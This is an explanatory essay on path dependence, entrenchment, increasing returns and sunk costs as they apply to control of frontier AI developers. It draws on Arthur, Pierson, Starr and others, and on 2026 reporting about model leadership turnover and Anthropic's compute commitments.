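# Path dependence and entrenchment in the governance of frontier AI developers

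## What path dependence and entrenchment mean for control of an AI developer

A frontier AI developer, such as OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT) or Anthropic (which makes Claude), is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability reached so far. The power to decide what such a company builds and who may use it can be hard to shift once established. Social scientists have long studied the same problem in railways, constitutions and pension schemes, and they have two main terms for it. Path dependence is a process in which early events that could have gone otherwise set off self-reinforcing effects that make it harder to switch to an alternative later. Entrenchment means that an arrangement is hard to undo even when many of the people it affects want to undo it.

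### What control covers

Control of a developer means the recognised authority to decide what it trains, releases and safeguards, and to remove those who decide. Training decisions cover whether to build a model, how large to make it and what to teach it. Release decisions cover whether to offer the model to the public, to selected customers or to nobody outside the company. Safeguards are the limits on a model's use and the protections around it, such as rules about which requests it should refuse, monitoring of its users and security against theft of the model.

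Ownership matters because owners usually choose the board, and a sale of the company can hand every other decision to someone new. But it is an imperfect guide to control, because some shares carry no votes and a foundation with a small stake may still appoint most of the directors. The power to remove people matters more than it looks, because whoever can dismiss a chief executive can eventually change decisions on training, release or safeguards by appointing someone who will decide differently.

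Control in this sense has to be recognised by other people. An engineer with the right password may be able to switch a model off, and a thief who copies it can run it, but neither has control, because nobody accepts that the choice is theirs to make.

Lab-internal control is control by a developer's founders, executives, board, trust or foundation. State control is control by a government through law, orders, contracts or ownership. A company can be subject to both at once. For example, its board may pick the next model to train, while a statute sets tests that the model must pass before release and a defence ministry that buys the model attaches conditions to its use. So asking whether "the company" or "the government" controls a developer makes little sense without specifying which decision is meant.

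### Path dependence, weak and strong

In the weak sense, path dependence means only that what a company did earlier affects what it does later. This is true of every company, so it explains almost nothing about any particular one.

The strong sense of path dependence has three parts, and railway track shows all of them: a contingent start, self-reinforcement and costly exit. In the late 1820s, the engineer George Stephenson used a track width on the Liverpool and Manchester Railway that he knew from coal tramways, 4 feet 8½ inches between the rails. This start was contingent because the physics of trains didn't require that width. Spain, Russia and India built wider tracks that work well, and many engineers think a wider gauge performs better. The choice then reinforced itself, because each new line had a reason to match the lines it would join, which made the same width more attractive to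 the next builder. Economists model this formally as increasing returns. Exit became costly once thousands of miles of track and the trains to run on them existed, because a country that wanted another width had to replace both. More than half of the world's railways now use Stephenson's gauge.

To claim strong path dependence in the control of an AI company, one has to show three things. The founders must have had a real choice during a short period of openness, which political scientists call a critical juncture. Something must have reinforced the chosen arrangement over time, such as investors who bought in on its terms or staff who joined because of it. And the arrangement must now be very hard to abandon. An old founding document that is still in force does not establish all three. If the law or the investors would have forced the same structure on the founders whatever they had first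 picked, the start was not contingent and the early choice explains little.

Lock-in is the end state of such a process, in which no available actor is both able and willing to do what leaving the arrangement would require. Whether an arrangement is locked in therefore depends on who is available and what they are willing to do. A small foundation may be unable to make a change that a government could make in a month, and an arrangement that nobody is willing to leave this year may seem worth leaving after a scandal. The claim that advanced AI could make some arrangement permanent is much stronger and needs its own evidence.

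AI policy writers took up this vocabulary early. Stix (2021), in *Foundations for the Future*, looked at the public bodies that governments would need for AI, shortly after the European Commission proposed its AI Act. She worried that governments would design these bodies around the current view of the technology, even though experts disagreed about where it was going, and that the bodies would then limit what later governments could do. Her claim that new institutions are difficult to change drew on earlier political science. Specialised AI agencies hardly existed in 2021, so the claim was a reasonable expectation rather than a finding about AI. Stix also noted that building a new institution may be quicker and cheaper than reforming an old one. People who cannot change an entrenched body can therefore sometimes set up another beside it.

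### What counts as entrenched

*Entrenchment* (Starr, 2019) describes much of today's politics as a struggle to make changes that opponents will find difficult to undo. Starr, a sociologist, draws on cases that include inherited landed wealth, American slavery and the welfare state. Krammer's review of the book for management scholars, *Entrenchment, Wealth, Power, and the Constitution of Democratic Societies*, sets out Starr's three proposed mechanisms. People can entrench something on purpose, for example by writing it into a constitution. Feedback can entrench it, as when a policy creates its own supporters. It can also become part of people's beliefs, habits and social ties, which Starr calls cultural entrenchment. Only feedback looks much like path dependence. A founder who writes a charter that is hard to amend entrenches an arrangement immediately, without an initial accident or a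 slow build-up.

*Political Entrenchment and Public Law* (Levinson and Sachs, 2015) defines entrenchment more generally, as political change becoming more difficult than it otherwise would, or should, be. It distinguishes formal entrenchment, which works through rules about how to make changes, from functional entrenchment, which has the same effect without altering those rules. Its standard example of functional entrenchment is Social Security, the American public pension programme. No special legal barrier protects the programme from repeal, but it created millions of beneficiaries who will fight for it, as President Roosevelt intended. Functional entrenchment can also be unintended. Congress casually exempted existing coal plants from strict rules in the Clean Air Act of 1970, and the exemption created an interest group that obstructed pollution and climate measures for decades.

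Formal and informal entrenchment both matter for a company. A charter clause that requires a two-thirds vote is formal entrenchment, and anyone can read it. Informal entrenchment can be just as strong. If staff hold shares whose value depends on the current chief executive, and would leave if the board dismissed that person, an analyst who reads only the legal documents will miss how hard the chief executive is to remove.

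In *Democracy's Long Game*, an interview conducted by the sociologist DiMaggio, Starr pointed out that a society can entrench institutions that contradict each other, as the United States did with slavery and its founding principles of equality. Control from within a lab and control by the state could plausibly conflict in the same way. If a board that nobody can remove faced a law that nobody can repeal, we couldn't tell which would prevail just from knowing that both were entrenched.

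### Three boards that have not changed

Imagine three AI companies, each of which has had the same board for ten years.

A company may keep its board because the arrangement works best, and shareholders, staff and regulators prefer it to the alternatives they have considered. Levinson and Sachs insist that this kind of survival is not evidence of entrenchment. Laws against homicide have lasted a very long time, but nobody thinks they are entrenched, because a majority would gladly pass them again. A board that people would appoint again today is not entrenched either.

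Suppose the staff like the board because ten years under it have taught them to. Levinson and Sachs accept that such a shift in preferences could count as entrenchment, but for their purposes they take preferences as given, however people came by them, and look only for obstacles to acting on them. That approach seems right for companies too, mainly because the alternative requires guessing what people would have wanted if their past had been different.

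A company may still have its old board only because nobody has tried to change it. The board may look solid from outside, but there is no evidence of whether it would survive a challenge. Starr told DiMaggio that a pattern looks entrenched in law only while no determined opponent is working to undermine it. His example was the American law on national emergencies. Congress wrote it at a time when it trusted presidents and did not clearly define an emergency. That gap became important when President Trump used the law to get around Congress's refusal to pay for a border wall. A board that has never faced a hostile investor or a rebellious staff might be just as weakly protected.

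If nobody tried to replace the board because the shareholders never thought about it, the board persists through inattention. If they wanted a new one but gave up after taking legal advice and learning how much it would cost, the cost keeps the board in place, and the company belongs with the next case.

At the remaining company, people want a different board, but replacing it would be too difficult or damaging. Perhaps the directors must consent to their own removal, the lenders can call in their loans if the board changes, and the senior researchers have said they will resign. Of the three boards, only this one is entrenched. In *The Eternal Power Elite*, a review of Starr's book, Wolfe quotes a fitting comparison, that many features of a society resemble the winding streets of an old city, which survive partly because tearing them up would cost too much.

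To show that a board is entrenched, one needs evidence that somebody wanted to remove it and an account of what stopped them. A list of directors' names would not show whether the three companies differ in this respect.

### Reversing a decision and moving authority

A company can halt a model in a day, even if the authority to halt it stays with the same people for years. A dramatic reversal by a developer therefore may not show that its governance is flexible, though people often take it as a sign that it is. If one executive releases a model on Monday and withdraws it on Friday, the decision has been reversed without any change in the executive's authority.

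Starr similarly distinguishes ordinary politics from struggles over entrenchment. Ordinary politics, he told DiMaggio, concerns reversible policies. One government raises a budget, the next cuts it, and the losers expect another chance. In a struggle over entrenchment, the losers may not recover for a very long time. Most public argument about AI companies is ordinary politics in this sense. It concerns particular releases or safeguards, even when the more lasting question is who will make later decisions about them.

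A decision can also be permanent when the people in control are easy to replace. If a company publishes the weights of a model, which are the numbers that make it up, anyone can keep a copy. No later board can call back every copy, even if shareholders replace the whole board the following week.

### Three measures

Levinson and Sachs end up doubting their own concept of entrenchment, because nearly every decision limits later ones somehow and majorities constantly fail to get their way. This makes it hard to distinguish entrenchment from the ordinary limits on what people can change. They have a point, and the practical answer is to treat entrenchment as a matter of degree. Three measures are enough for most purposes: who must agree to a change, what must be spent or given up to make it, and how long it takes. The table applies them to an imagined company in which the chief executive has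 the power to halt a model and some shareholders want to give that power to an outside safety committee.

| Measure | Halting a model | Changing who may halt it |
|---|---|---|
| Who must agree | The chief executive | The board and the holders of most voting shares |
| What it costs | Sales lost while the model is unavailable | Legal work, concessions to those who lose power, staff who leave |
| How long it takes | A day | Several years |

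Consent, cost and time all need to be considered because a change can be easy in one respect and hard in another. A change that would bankrupt the company may need only one person's signature, while a cheap and popular change may need the consent of a dozen bodies, any of which can refuse. Political scientists call such bodies veto players. Time matters separately because a reform that takes four years is of little use against a model due for release in the spring.

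The measures also need a baseline, and Levinson and Sachs find two in the legal literature. One is how hard the change would be through a process that follows the majority's wishes more closely. The other is how hard it was to create the arrangement. The two baselines can give different answers. For example, it is unclear whether the US Constitution is entrenched by the second, because adopting it also took supermajorities.

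The majority baseline is hard to apply to companies because they have no agreed electorate. Shareholders, staff, users and the general public might each produce a different majority, so anyone who uses this baseline has to say whose wishes count. Comparing an arrangement with its starting point is easier. If five founders could adopt a charter in an afternoon, and amending it now takes two years and the agreement of forty investors, the arrangement has become more entrenched on at least two of the measures.

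### Good arrangements can be entrenched too

Starr uses "entrenchment" neutrally, though people commonly apply the word to privilege. He told DiMaggio that he is equally interested in how the rule of law and social protection become hard to reverse. In his sense, something entrenched is difficult to change but not necessarily permanent.

The case for deliberate entrenchment is that people make promises they will later be tempted to break. Levinson and Sachs mention constitutions and independent central banks, which protect a chosen policy from short-sighted decisions and let others plan around it. An AI company's promise to test every model before release, like a government's promise to keep inflation low, is most tempting to break when it matters most. A promise that the next chief executive can easily cancel offers little protection. But making the promise hard to cancel also makes it hard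 to correct if the tests turn out to measure the wrong thing, which is a serious drawback when the technology changes this quickly.

Entrenchment can also provoke the opposition that ends it. Wolfe gives the example of *Roe v. Wade*, the 1973 ruling that made access to abortion a constitutional right in the United States. By his account, the ruling angered opponents partly because it took the issue out of ordinary politics, and their resentment fed a decades-long movement. The Supreme Court overturned *Roe* in 2022.

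## Increasing returns

Under increasing returns, each step along a path makes the next step on the same path more attractive, which is why railway builders kept copying Stephenson's gauge. People who expect one AI company to pull away from all its rivals usually have some version of this in mind, as do people who think governments have waited too long to take control from the companies. The two claims need different evidence, and the evidence that one company will pull away is much weaker than many people assume.

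### Arthur's model of two technologies

The standard account comes from the economist W. Brian Arthur, who showed in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989) that chance events can commit an economy to one technology, even if it is not the best one, and that ordinary taxes and subsidies may then fail to move the economy to another. An earlier version of the model appears in his working paper *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983).

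In a simple model of increasing returns, many people must each replace a worn-out machine with technology A or technology B. They can't wait, and they keep what they buy. Half naturally prefer A and half prefer B, and this preference is worth 10 points. Both technologies improve with use, so each earlier buyer of a technology adds r points to its value for later buyers, with r = 2.

| Buyer | Value of A | Value of B |
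|---|---|---|
| Prefers A | 10 + 2 × (earlier buyers of A) | 2 × (earlier buyers of B) |
| Prefers B | 2 × (earlier buyers of A) | 10 + 2 × (earlier buyers of B) |

A buyer who prefers A values it 10 points more than B at the start. That advantage shrinks by r points for each buyer by which B leads, so she chooses B once its lead exceeds 10/r, which is 5 when r = 2. At a lead of exactly 5, she values A and B equally, and we can assume she chooses A. At a lead of 6, she values B 2 points more and buys it, although she would have rejected it at the start.

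Arthur supposes an observer who knows all of this except the order in which the buyers arrive. To that observer, each new buyer is equally likely to prefer A or B. While neither technology leads by more than 5, each buyer chooses the one they prefer, so A's lead rises or falls by one with each purchase. This is a random walk, and it cannot stay within those limits forever. Eventually one technology leads by 6, which takes 36 buyers on average with these numbers. From then on both kinds of buyer choose that technology, so every purchase widens its lead.

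How soon lock-in happens depends heavily on the size of r. If each earlier buyer added only 0.1 points, B would have to lead by more than 100 buyers before anyone switched to it, and the average wait would be about 10,000 buyers. So evidence of increasing returns does not by itself show that lock-in is close. That also depends on how strong the effect is compared with people's reasons for choosing differently.

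A strong preference for one option makes it more likely to win but does not guarantee it. If the people who prefer B prefer it by 20 points, they keep choosing it until A leads by 11, and B wins about 65% of the time. The observer can calculate these odds in advance but cannot predict which option will win.

Small incentives stop working once buyers have converged. When B leads by 20, even someone who prefers A would gain 30 points more from buying B than A, so a 10-point subsidy on A changes nobody's choice. On the first day, the same subsidy would have cancelled the other group's preference for B and very probably decided the contest in A's favor.

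Arthur also worked out when none of this happens. If popularity has no effect on value, nobody switches and each technology's share approaches one half. If popularity makes a technology worse, buyers turn away from whichever is ahead. His example is hydroelectric power, which becomes more expensive as good dam sites run out. If the gains from use eventually level off, both technologies can survive.

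### The Pólya urn

Increasing returns do not always produce a single winner. In *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics* (2000), the political scientist Paul Pierson illustrates this with the Pólya urn, a standard example from probability theory. A very large urn starts with one red ball and one black ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats this until the urn is full.

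The urn starts with one ball of each colour. If the first draw is red, the chance of red on the next draw rises from one half to two thirds. Later draws have little effect, because one more ball among a thousand moves the share of red by at most a tenth of a percentage point. The share settles down, but nobody can predict where. Every final share is equally likely, so the urn is as likely to end up between 50% and 60% red as between 90% and 100%.

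In the urn model, a colour that makes up 30% of the urn still comes up in 30% of draws, whereas in Arthur's model all buyers end up choosing the leader. Pierson thinks that a model with only two possible end states probably fits many path-dependent social processes better. But the urn may well be the better model for an industry in which customers want different things. An early lead could leave one AI company with a lasting 40% of the market and a rival with a lasting 25%. The survival of several competitors would then not prove that early luck had stopped mattering.

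### The QWERTY dispute

The QWERTY keyboard is the most famous and most contested example of increasing returns. In Arthur's telling, Christopher Sholes arranged the keys of his typewriter in 1873 so that the type bars would jam less often, which put the letters QWERTY at the start of the top row. The Remington factory in New York produced about a thousand of these machines. Employers bought them, typists learned on them, and other manufacturers copied the layout. The Dvorak keyboard, a rival layout from 1932, was reportedly 35% faster but never displaced QWERTY. The economic historian Paul David made the example well known in 1985, when he argued that competition had driven the industry to standardise too early on the wrong system.

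The economists Liebowitz and Margolis, in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, reject that conclusion. They had already disputed the keyboard story in an article of 1990, and here they attack the general idea by distinguishing three degrees of path dependence:

- First-degree path dependence does no harm. Someone who once parted his hair on the left may do so for life, and lose nothing by it.
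- Second-degree path dependence leads to a result that people regret, but they could not have known better when they chose.
- Third-degree path dependence is an avoidable mistake. A better option was known and achievable, and people still failed to take it.

A mistake is a market failure only if it was avoidable, and Liebowitz and Margolis think avoidable mistakes are rare. They complain that writers show that the past affects the present, which nobody disputes, and then treat this as support for the much stronger claim that markets produce avoidable errors.

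Liebowitz and Margolis base their main argument on an example of Arthur's in which the first buyer gets 10 from A and 4 from B, but B improves faster and would be better if enough people used it. Buyers who see only their own immediate payoff all choose A. Liebowitz and Margolis answer that anyone who knows B's potential can make money from it. They recast A and B as two places where firms might settle, each with a single landowner. If a hundred firms will eventually come, the owner of A can afford to spend up to 1,450 on attracting the early ones and the owner of B up to 2,090, so B should win despite its worse start. An avoidable mistake therefore requires that somebody knows about the better option and that nobody manages to profit from it.

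They also describe a case in which the early leader lost. Sony began selling its Betamax video recorder in 1975 and had the American market almost to itself for nearly two years. RCA brought out machines in the rival VHS format in the summer of 1977, and VHS was outselling Betamax within months. By their account, the picture quality was similar, but buyers wanted longer recording times, and the larger VHS cassette held more tape.

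David (2000), in *Path dependence, its critics and the quest for ‘historical economics’*, replied that this classification sorts results by how efficient they are, whereas path dependence describes how a process reaches its result. David uses lock-in to mean that a system has entered a region, good or bad, that it cannot leave without an outside shock. His example of a shock is microwave transmission, which from the 1950s undermined the American system of telephone regulation and eventually contributed to the break-up of AT&T.

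David also thinks Liebowitz and Margolis win the argument by definition. They call path dependence serious only when everyone would gain from leaving, even after covering all the costs of leaving. Rational people would already have left such a situation, so examples are naturally hard to find. Meanwhile, people may spend heavily on living with an old choice. David's example is the repair of software that could not handle the year 2000. Economists count that work as productive investment, though some of it was the delayed cost of an earlier decision.

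The keyboard is a poor example of market error because the evidence that a better layout lost is disputed. David's definition is more useful for questions about control, because whether a board or a government agency is hard to replace doesn't depend on whether a better one was available at the start. Liebowitz and Margolis's argument still matters for companies, since investors with enough money and patience can pay for a latecomer to catch up.

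### Why politics corrects itself less

Pierson takes from Arthur four features that produce increasing returns and, following the economic historian Douglass North, finds them all in political institutions. The first is set-up costs, since a new organisation is expensive to create and people would rather use one that exists. The second is learning, because people get better at working within a system the longer they use it. The third is coordination, because an arrangement is often more useful when others have adopted it as well. The fourth is adaptive expectations, meaning that people back whatever they expect to win, which helps it to win.

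A new agency that licenses AI models could show all four sources of increasing returns. Legislators would have to fund and staff it. Companies would hire people who know its procedures, and other countries might accept its licences to avoid the work of licensing models themselves. Anyone who expected the agency to last would plan around it, which would make it more likely to last.

Pierson adds authority as a source of reinforcement, which Arthur's buyers lack. Officeholders can use their authority to change the rules in ways that help them stay in office. A small early advantage can grow until opponents give up, which can look like agreement to outsiders.

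He then argues that a bad path is harder to leave in politics than in markets. Citizens cannot opt out of a law the way employees can leave a terrible boss, and few public agencies risk losing their work to a rival, as a badly run company does. Political failure is also harder to spot because politics has no measure like price or profit.

Switching is also harder because the costs arrive soon and the benefits arrive later, often when someone else is in charge. In 1981 David Stockman, President Reagan's budget director, declined to tackle Social Security's long-term deficit because it would be another person's problem in 2010. Politicians who expect to lose power also often deliberately make what they create hard to change, even if this limits their own options.

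Pierson's answer to Liebowitz and Margolis is that politics has no counterpart to the far-sighted investor who rescues a better technology, because nobody can patent a better constitution or raise venture capital for it. This contrast between laws and products seems right to me, but it is an argument about incentives and doesn't show how often bad institutions survive.

 

His evidence for persistence includes Theda Skocpol's study of very large American voluntary associations. Of the 40 founded before 1900, 19 kept their membership above 1% of the population (0.5% for single-sex groups) for at least five decades. This fits both increasing returns and the simpler explanation that members kept finding the associations useful.

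Pierson concedes that governments can sometimes do what markets cannot. Britain's government, for example, moved the country towards metric units by making everyone switch together. He thinks this worked because switching was cheap and the main difficulty was coordination.

AI developers fall somewhere between ordinary firms and states. Pierson expects the owners of an ordinary firm to be able to remake it as they choose, which suggests that control within a lab should be easier to correct than state control. That expectation fails if the founders have given the owners' usual powers to someone else.

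### Three claims about AI

When people say that increasing returns will entrench control of AI, they may mean a company, private developers as a class, or a rule. Each claim involves different people making different choices.

| What might become entrenched | Whose choices matter | What could reinforce them |
|---|---|---|
| One company | Customers, investors and staff | Revenue buys computing power, which produces better models and more revenue |
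| Private developers as a class | Governments, voters and investors | Expertise, money and political influence collect in companies |
| A governance rule | Developers, auditors and legislators | Each adopter makes the rule cheaper and safer for the next to copy |

Evidence for one row can be weak evidence for another. For example, a company may lose its lead to a competitor while private developers as a class become harder to regulate, and a rule may outlast the company that wrote it.

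### Does the leading company stay ahead?

The argument about a single company is that revenue feeds a loop. It pays for computing power, often through long contracts, which the company uses to train a more capable model. That model attracts more customers, whose payments fund the next round. *W. Brian Arthur*, the Santa Fe Institute's profile of the economist, cites Facebook's victory over Myspace and Google's over Yahoo as cases where an early lead grew into dominance. For the same to happen in AI, each round has to leave the leader further ahead. If its rivals grow just as fast, all the companies get bigger without any of them becoming entrenched.

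The Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined measure of what language models can do, gives one way to check how long a lead lasts. In July 2026, *The Epoch Brief*, published by the research organisation that compiles the index, Epoch AI, reported that OpenAI's GPT-4 held first place for roughly a year after its release in March 2023. The next-longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* adds that the lead has changed hands 17 times since Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 in early 2024, and that the median lead lasted about seven weeks.

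These figures count models, so they exaggerate the turnover among companies. Epoch AI lists the models that set new records from September 2024 onward among reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. The first five are o1-mini, o1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and o3-pro. Google DeepMind made the Gemini model and OpenAI made the other four, so only two of the four changes of leading model were also changes of leading company.

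Still, companies do lose the lead and regain it. In June 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 took first place from OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, as ProPakistani reported. The last Anthropic model to lead was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024. In Arthur's model, a technology that has fallen behind the barrier never returns, so Anthropic's return after such a long gap is good evidence that no rival had locked it out.

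The margins are also tiny. Claude Fable 5 scored 161 and GPT-5.5 Pro scored 160. Epoch's 90% confidence intervals for the early reasoning models are about three to five points wide, so some changes at the top may just be measurement error. The frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so a one-point lead equals less than four weeks of progress.

If the leaders' advantage compounded, open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, should also fall steadily further behind. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months, or 8 points, since January 2026. The figure in months needs some caution, because at 14 points a year it would take nearly seven months to gain 8 points. An average over part of one year also can't show whether the gap is growing, but it does show that companies without the leaders' closed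 models can get fairly close to them.

Capability is only one part of the loop, however. A company could drop to second place for two months and keep almost all of its customers, because they have built products around its models or barely notice the difference. Its revenue would then keep paying for computing power even while another company led the index. A proper test would track each company's share of revenue and use over several years to see how it changes when the company's models fall behind. Growth in a company's own revenue would not be enough evidence, because its rivals may be growing faster.

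The index is strong evidence against one company having already won in Arthur's sense. It does not rule out the pattern of the Pólya urn, in which a few companies keep unequal but stable shares. Liebowitz and Margolis offer a plausible reason for the turnover: investors who believe in a company that is behind can fund it through years of losses, like the landowner who pays early settlers to come to the better site.

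### When leaders change but private control does not

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic made all the leading models named above. When the lead passes from one of them to another, private companies still decide which models get trained, rather than a government. Rivalry might even help private developers as a group. An investor who loses faith in one company can move to another without leaving the industry, and each company can tell legislators that strict rules would hand the lead to a competitor.

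Companies' continued lead in frontier AI could have causes other than increasing returns. Training a frontier model costs a great deal, and perhaps few universities or governments have wanted to pay. That would be a barrier to entry even without any feedback. To show feedback, one would need evidence that each year of private leadership makes public control harder to establish the next year, for instance because the experts who could run a public laboratory have gone to work for the companies.

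In *Regulating AI* (2025), a chapter for the National Bureau of Economic Research, the economist Steven Callander describes a political route by which this could happen. He calls regulation of a new technology a race. Policymakers need to see the technology in use before they know which rules are needed, but use makes the industry grow, and growth gives it political power. By the time policymakers know which rules are needed, they may no longer be able to impose them.

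In Callander's account, an industry's political power depends on how many votes are tied to it, how sympathetic the public is to it, how much money it can spend, and whether its supporters live where they can affect elections. Market success does not directly give an industry that power. He mentions the cryptocurrency industry's election spending as a warning.

Callander's argument about technology builds on this. The first companies in the market are also the first to gain influence with politicians. If a newcomer threatens them with a different technical approach, they can lobby for standards that favour their own. Newcomers can see this coming, so they stay close to the established approach and try to do it better than the early companies. The first approach then becomes locked in, and nobody finds out whether another would have been better. Callander regards this as pure waste because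 lobbying, unlike learning by doing, doesn't make people better at using the technology.

The argument is coherent, but Callander doesn't test it on AI companies. It is compatible with frequent changes of leader, since companies that copy one approach could easily overtake each other. They might also copy that approach because it works best. The arrival of reasoning models is some evidence against the idea that the technology has stopped changing. Epoch AI found that the frontier has advanced by 14 points a year since then, compared with 6 for models without reasoning. But OpenAI, an established company, introduced the change, so it is weak evidence about whether outsiders with new ideas get a fair chance. Better evidence would be a promising approach that developers dropped because they expected standards to disfavor it.

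Growth does not always bring influence, either. Callander's account depends partly on public sympathy, which an industry can lose as it expands. If people come to fear AI or blame it for the loss of their jobs, growth could create opponents faster than allies and so reduce the industry's influence.

Callander suggests two ways to slow the industry's political rise. Legislators could give authority over AI to an independent agency before the companies are strong enough to shape it, though he accepts that the industry might capture the agency. Or they could keep the sources of political power in separate companies, so that the firms with the most money don't also have the most jobs and the most popular products. Both measures would act before the lead grows large, when a modest intervention can still change the result, as in Arthur's model.

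### Rules that spread by copying

Suppose an AI developer publishes a policy stating which dangerous abilities it will test for and which results would stop a release. A second developer copies the policy because copying is quicker than writing its own and looks respectable to customers. Auditors learn to check compliance with it. A legislature that needs a definition of adequate testing then borrows the wording. By then, a developer with a different policy has to justify the difference to customers, auditors and legislators.

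The governance of frontier AI developers has all four of Pierson's features and mostly lacks the remedy that Liebowitz and Margolis rely on, in which the owner of a better technology pays people to adopt it early and recovers the money later. Nobody owns a better testing rule in that way, and its benefits go largely to the public, so a developer that paid its competitors to adopt one would be unlikely to recover the money.

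A government might find it easier to replace a rule that developers follow mainly because others do than to replace a powerful company. If developers stick to an outdated test for this reason, a law could move them all to a new one on the same day, as with a switch to metric units. This becomes harder if the change itself has drawbacks, for example if years of earlier results would no longer be comparable.

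Developers may also copy a rule's wording but set very different thresholds, or let very different people decide whether to stop a release. The spread of a rule is therefore weak evidence of who has control in each company. If the rule becomes outdated, David's account of how people live with old choices suggests that developers will add new tests to the existing policy long before anyone agrees to start again.

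## Sunk costs, switching costs and long-term commitments

Even without increasing returns, a company may stay on a path because leaving it costs too much. The payments an AI developer has promised to make matter far more here than the billions it has already spent, which people often cite, mostly wrongly, as the explanation. These promises became very large in 2026. By November, Anthropic had committed to about $900bn of future payments, nearly all for compute, meaning the chips and data centres that train and run AI models.

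### Four things that people call sunk costs

Suppose a developer has spent $10bn on a data centre and is considering moving its work elsewhere. Four different things might hold it back, and people commonly call all of them sunk costs.

| What it is | Example | Should it affect the decision? |
|---|---|---|
| Past outlay | The $10bn spent on the data centre | No, because the company cannot recover it either way |
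| Switching cost | $1bn to rewrite software for different chips | Yes, because staying avoids it |
| Contracted payment | $200m a year owed to an electricity supplier until 2035 | Only if moving changes the amount, or if the company could run out of cash |
| Tendency to persist | Executives who don't want to admit that the site was a mistake | No |

Strictly speaking, only the past outlay is a sunk cost. It should not affect the decision because it is the same whatever the company does next. If staying will bring in $4bn from now on and moving will bring in $5bn after all further costs, moving is better by $1bn. Subtracting the original $10bn from both gives losses of $6bn and $5bn, and moving is still better by $1bn.

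People often let sunk costs influence their decisions. Someone who has paid for a cinema ticket may sit through a film they dislike so as not to waste the money, even though they could leave for free. Executives may likewise continue with a data centre because of what they have already spent on it, especially if they approved it themselves. But outsiders will struggle to prove this, because a company may have good reasons to continue with an expensive project.

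### How past spending still entrenches

A company can be right to keep a data centre it has already paid for, even when a newer design offers a better return. Suppose the existing centre cost $10bn and earns $1bn a year above its running costs, while a newer design would cost $12bn and earn $1.5bn. A company starting from nothing would prefer the newer design, which earns 12.5% of its price each year instead of 10%. The owner of the existing centre would have to spend $12bn to gain an extra $0.5bn a year, so it makes sense to keep the old one. This holds only until the old chips wear out or fall too far behind newer ones.

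Spending also creates groups with an interest in seeing it continue. *Anthropic signs $45B compute deal with Britain's Nscale* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent $45bn of capacity over six years at a West Virginia campus run by Nscale, a British company then weeks away from listing its shares in New York. Nscale's shareholders and lenders now have a reason to want the campus busy, and so does anyone in West Virginia whose job or tax revenue depends on it. They could oppose a law to slow AI development, much as pensioners defend Social Security, even though they have no say in what Anthropic trains.

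### What a pause would cost

A hypothetical developer earns $5bn a month. It could avoid $1.5bn of costs by stopping work, but it owes $3bn for compute whether or not it uses any.

| Each month | Keep running | Pause fully |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $5bn | $0 |
| Avoidable costs | −$1.5bn | $0 |
| Compute contracts | −$3bn | −$3bn |
| Result | +$0.5bn | −$3bn |

With $9bn in cash, the company could pause for three months before it ran out of money.

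The company owes the $3bn compute bill whether it pauses or keeps running, so the bill doesn't affect the difference between the two. Even without it, pausing would leave the company $3.5bn a month worse off than running. But the bill limits how long the company can survive a pause, because the payments still due could make it insolvent. Money already spent has no such effect. If the company had paid for all its compute in advance, it would still give up $3.5bn a month by pausing, but its $9bn would stay in the bank and it could wait as long as it liked.

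Cancellation terms can therefore matter as much as the size of the bill. If the developer could end its contracts with 90 days' notice, its $9bn would just cover the notice period, and after that the pause would use no more cash. The developer would then have to find new compute before restarting.

The company would also need its customers back. If revenue recovered to only $4.5bn, the company would just break even, and below that it would lose money every month.

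A developer could instead stop training new models and keep selling the old ones, which would cost much less at first. How long that would work depends on how quickly customers leave for something newer. More than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in a recent quarter came from models less than six months old, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. Anthropic would not necessarily lose that share of its revenue within six months of a pause, because customers moved to the new models when Anthropic offered them, and if every developer paused, nobody would have a newer model to switch to.

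### What Anthropic has promised to pay

Anthropic disclosed its commitments in a prospectus, the document a company files before selling shares to the public. Some early reports put them at about $750bn. That figure appears to combine more than $600bn of commitments with another $150bn under negotiation. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s New Prospectus Shows Revenue Is Growing Fast* gives both of these amounts, citing a draft seen by the Wall Street Journal.

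The 10 November 2026 version of Anthropic's IPO prospectus puts its compute commitments at $900.9bn. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports that $70.7bn of this is due in the year after 30 September 2026. In total, $451.6bn is due by the end of 2030, and nearly all the rest between 2031 and 2045. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* reports a further $150bn to $175bn of arrangements with no fixed dollar commitment.

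Anthropic could still avoid some of these payments. A week earlier, when the total was $895.4bn, $213.8bn of it was subject to termination rights or to conditions such as financing and regulatory approval, according to Infobae's *Anthropic se comprometió a gastar USD 895.000 millones en centros de datos* (2026). The remaining amount, about $682bn or 76%, had no such provisions. The table below lists the main contracts, with terms from Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) and a later figure for Google from Infobae.

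| Supplier | Amount | Period | Can Anthropic leave? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom (leases of Google's TPU chips) | About $161.2bn | Five-year leases | Only on default |
| Google | At least $121.3bn | April 2026 to July 2033 | Only after a serious breach by Google |
| SpaceXAI | Up to $120.5bn | Into 2029 | Yes, with 90 days' notice from early 2027 |
| Amazon | At least $110bn | May 2026 to April 2036 | Only after a serious breach by Amazon |
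| Microsoft | At least $44.9bn | November 2026 to May 2033 | Only after a serious breach, or for capacity that Microsoft fails to deliver |
| Nscale | Up to $44.6bn | Into 2033 | Only in limited cases, such as missed delivery targets |
| Lambda | About $41.3bn | Into 2034 | Partly: either side can end $34.9bn of it if Lambda doesn't secure the site in time |

If Anthropic spends less than the $110bn minimum with Amazon, it must pay the difference, as Mint's *Why Anthropic could owe Amazon $110 b* explains. For example, if it used only $80bn of Amazon's services by April 2036, it would owe another $30bn.

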